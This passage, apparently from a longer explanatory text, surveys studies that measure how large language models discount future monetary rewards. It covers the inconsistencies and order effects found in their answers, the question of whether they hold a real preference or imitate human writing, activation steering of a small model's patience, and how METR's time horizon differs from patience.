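Evidence about existing systems comes mostly from questionnaires. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) lists several groups that have asked large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, about sooner and later rewards. Researchers usually offer the model a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, then vary the amounts and delays until its answer changes.

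*EconEvals* (2025) asked sixteen models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. It asked each question twenty times and reversed the order of the options in half of the repetitions. The interest rate that best fitted each model's choices ranged from 3.8 per cent a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro scored at least 0.80 out of 1 for consistency, and newer models tended to score higher. Giving the user one of thirty-six names made almost no difference.

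At these rates, a dollar next year is worth between 96 and 89 cents today, close to the weights that Peter and Ida give to next year's *utility*. But the models were choosing dollars for somebody else. Ida and Peter both discount dollars at 5 per cent, and a good financial adviser would use that rate for either of them. The models' answers could reflect what they have learned about interest rates and sensible advice. The fifteen models that *EconEvals* tested gave the matching answer at least 94 per cent of the time when told which interest rate the user wanted, which suggests that they can apply whatever rate the task calls for.

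In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a 27-question test that psychologists use on people. The test estimates k in the formula 1/(1+kD), which gives the weight of a reward D days away, so a higher k means steeper discounting.

| Group | k | Value today of $100 in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | $86 |
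| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $80 |
| People in a control group | 0.013 | $43 |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | $29 |

The models look far more patient than people. But Rios-Sialer and colleagues then raised the later reward step by step to find when two small Qwen3 models would switch to waiting, and the patience often disappeared. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning first, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, citing the need for immediate access to the money. Playing a heroin patient, it chose $47 now over $924 in 160 days but switched to waiting when the later reward was $925, with almost the same reasoning both times. In the same role, Qwen3-8B chose $54 in 117 days over $54 immediately. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that these models lack the stable preferences found in people.

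In another test, thirty models chose between $20,000 in six months and a sum of $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. When the question mentioned no deadline, Claude Opus 4.7 took the later sum 96 per cent of the time if it was listed second and 92 per cent if it was listed first. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 94 and 17 per cent. Averaging Sonnet's two figures would make it look moderately patient, but it was mostly responding to the order of the options.

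Even the steady answers are weak evidence of pure time preference. Waiting for the $100,000 earns a return of about 18 per cent a year, and waiting for the $500,000 earns about 40 per cent. Ida would also wait if she could borrow against the money at 5 per cent, because the return would exceed the interest.

### Preference or imitation

*Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models $1,000 now or a multiple of it some months later, and found that a hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely while an exponential one fitted badly. If GPT-4o cared about money in this way, it would have a reason to make its later selves more patient, as hyperbolic discounters do. But people discount hyperbolically too, and a model trained on what people write could reproduce the pattern without caring about money. The paper's main analysis also excluded models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve,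 so its results don't describe models in general.

Several other findings point towards imitation or the wording of the task. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that models and people agreed strongly on the value of travel time. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) measured how far prompts that encouraged a focus on the future or the present could change a model's choices. DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later options when the prompt favoured the future. The researchers also report that models able to reason about time in this way adopted a future orientation when deciding as AI systems. That could be a lasting preference or what the models have learned to expect of an AI in human writing.

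*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested models on choices between a smaller sum today and a later reward of about $25, $55 or $85. A person with ordinary preferences waits more often when the premium for waiting is larger or the delay is shorter. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, didn't follow this pattern.

These results are hard to reconcile if every model has a discount factor that the questions simply measure. They make more sense if the answers depend heavily on the role, the wording and the method, though *EconEvals* shows that newer models can be very consistent within one kind of question. A better test of preference would give a model control over resources that it used for its own task, then check whether it accepted losses now for gains later, and whether it did so at a similar rate across different tasks.

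Developers may not have to wait for such preferences to emerge. Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed Qwen3-4B's answers by adding a pattern to its internal activity while it ran, which raised the relative odds of a long-term answer about 3.4-fold. Adding the pattern in reverse made its answers more short-term. The researchers imposed both changes from outside, so neither depended on any reasons the model had to keep or change its own discount rate.

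METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports a widely quoted "time horizon" for each model, which can easily be confused with patience. It is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A longer time horizon means that the model can do more work without failing. A model might finish in an hour a task that would take a person a month, and it needn't care about anything beyond that hour to do so. Ida could use such a model to plan her next fifty years of spending, and she would still want to spend a tenth of her money in the first year.
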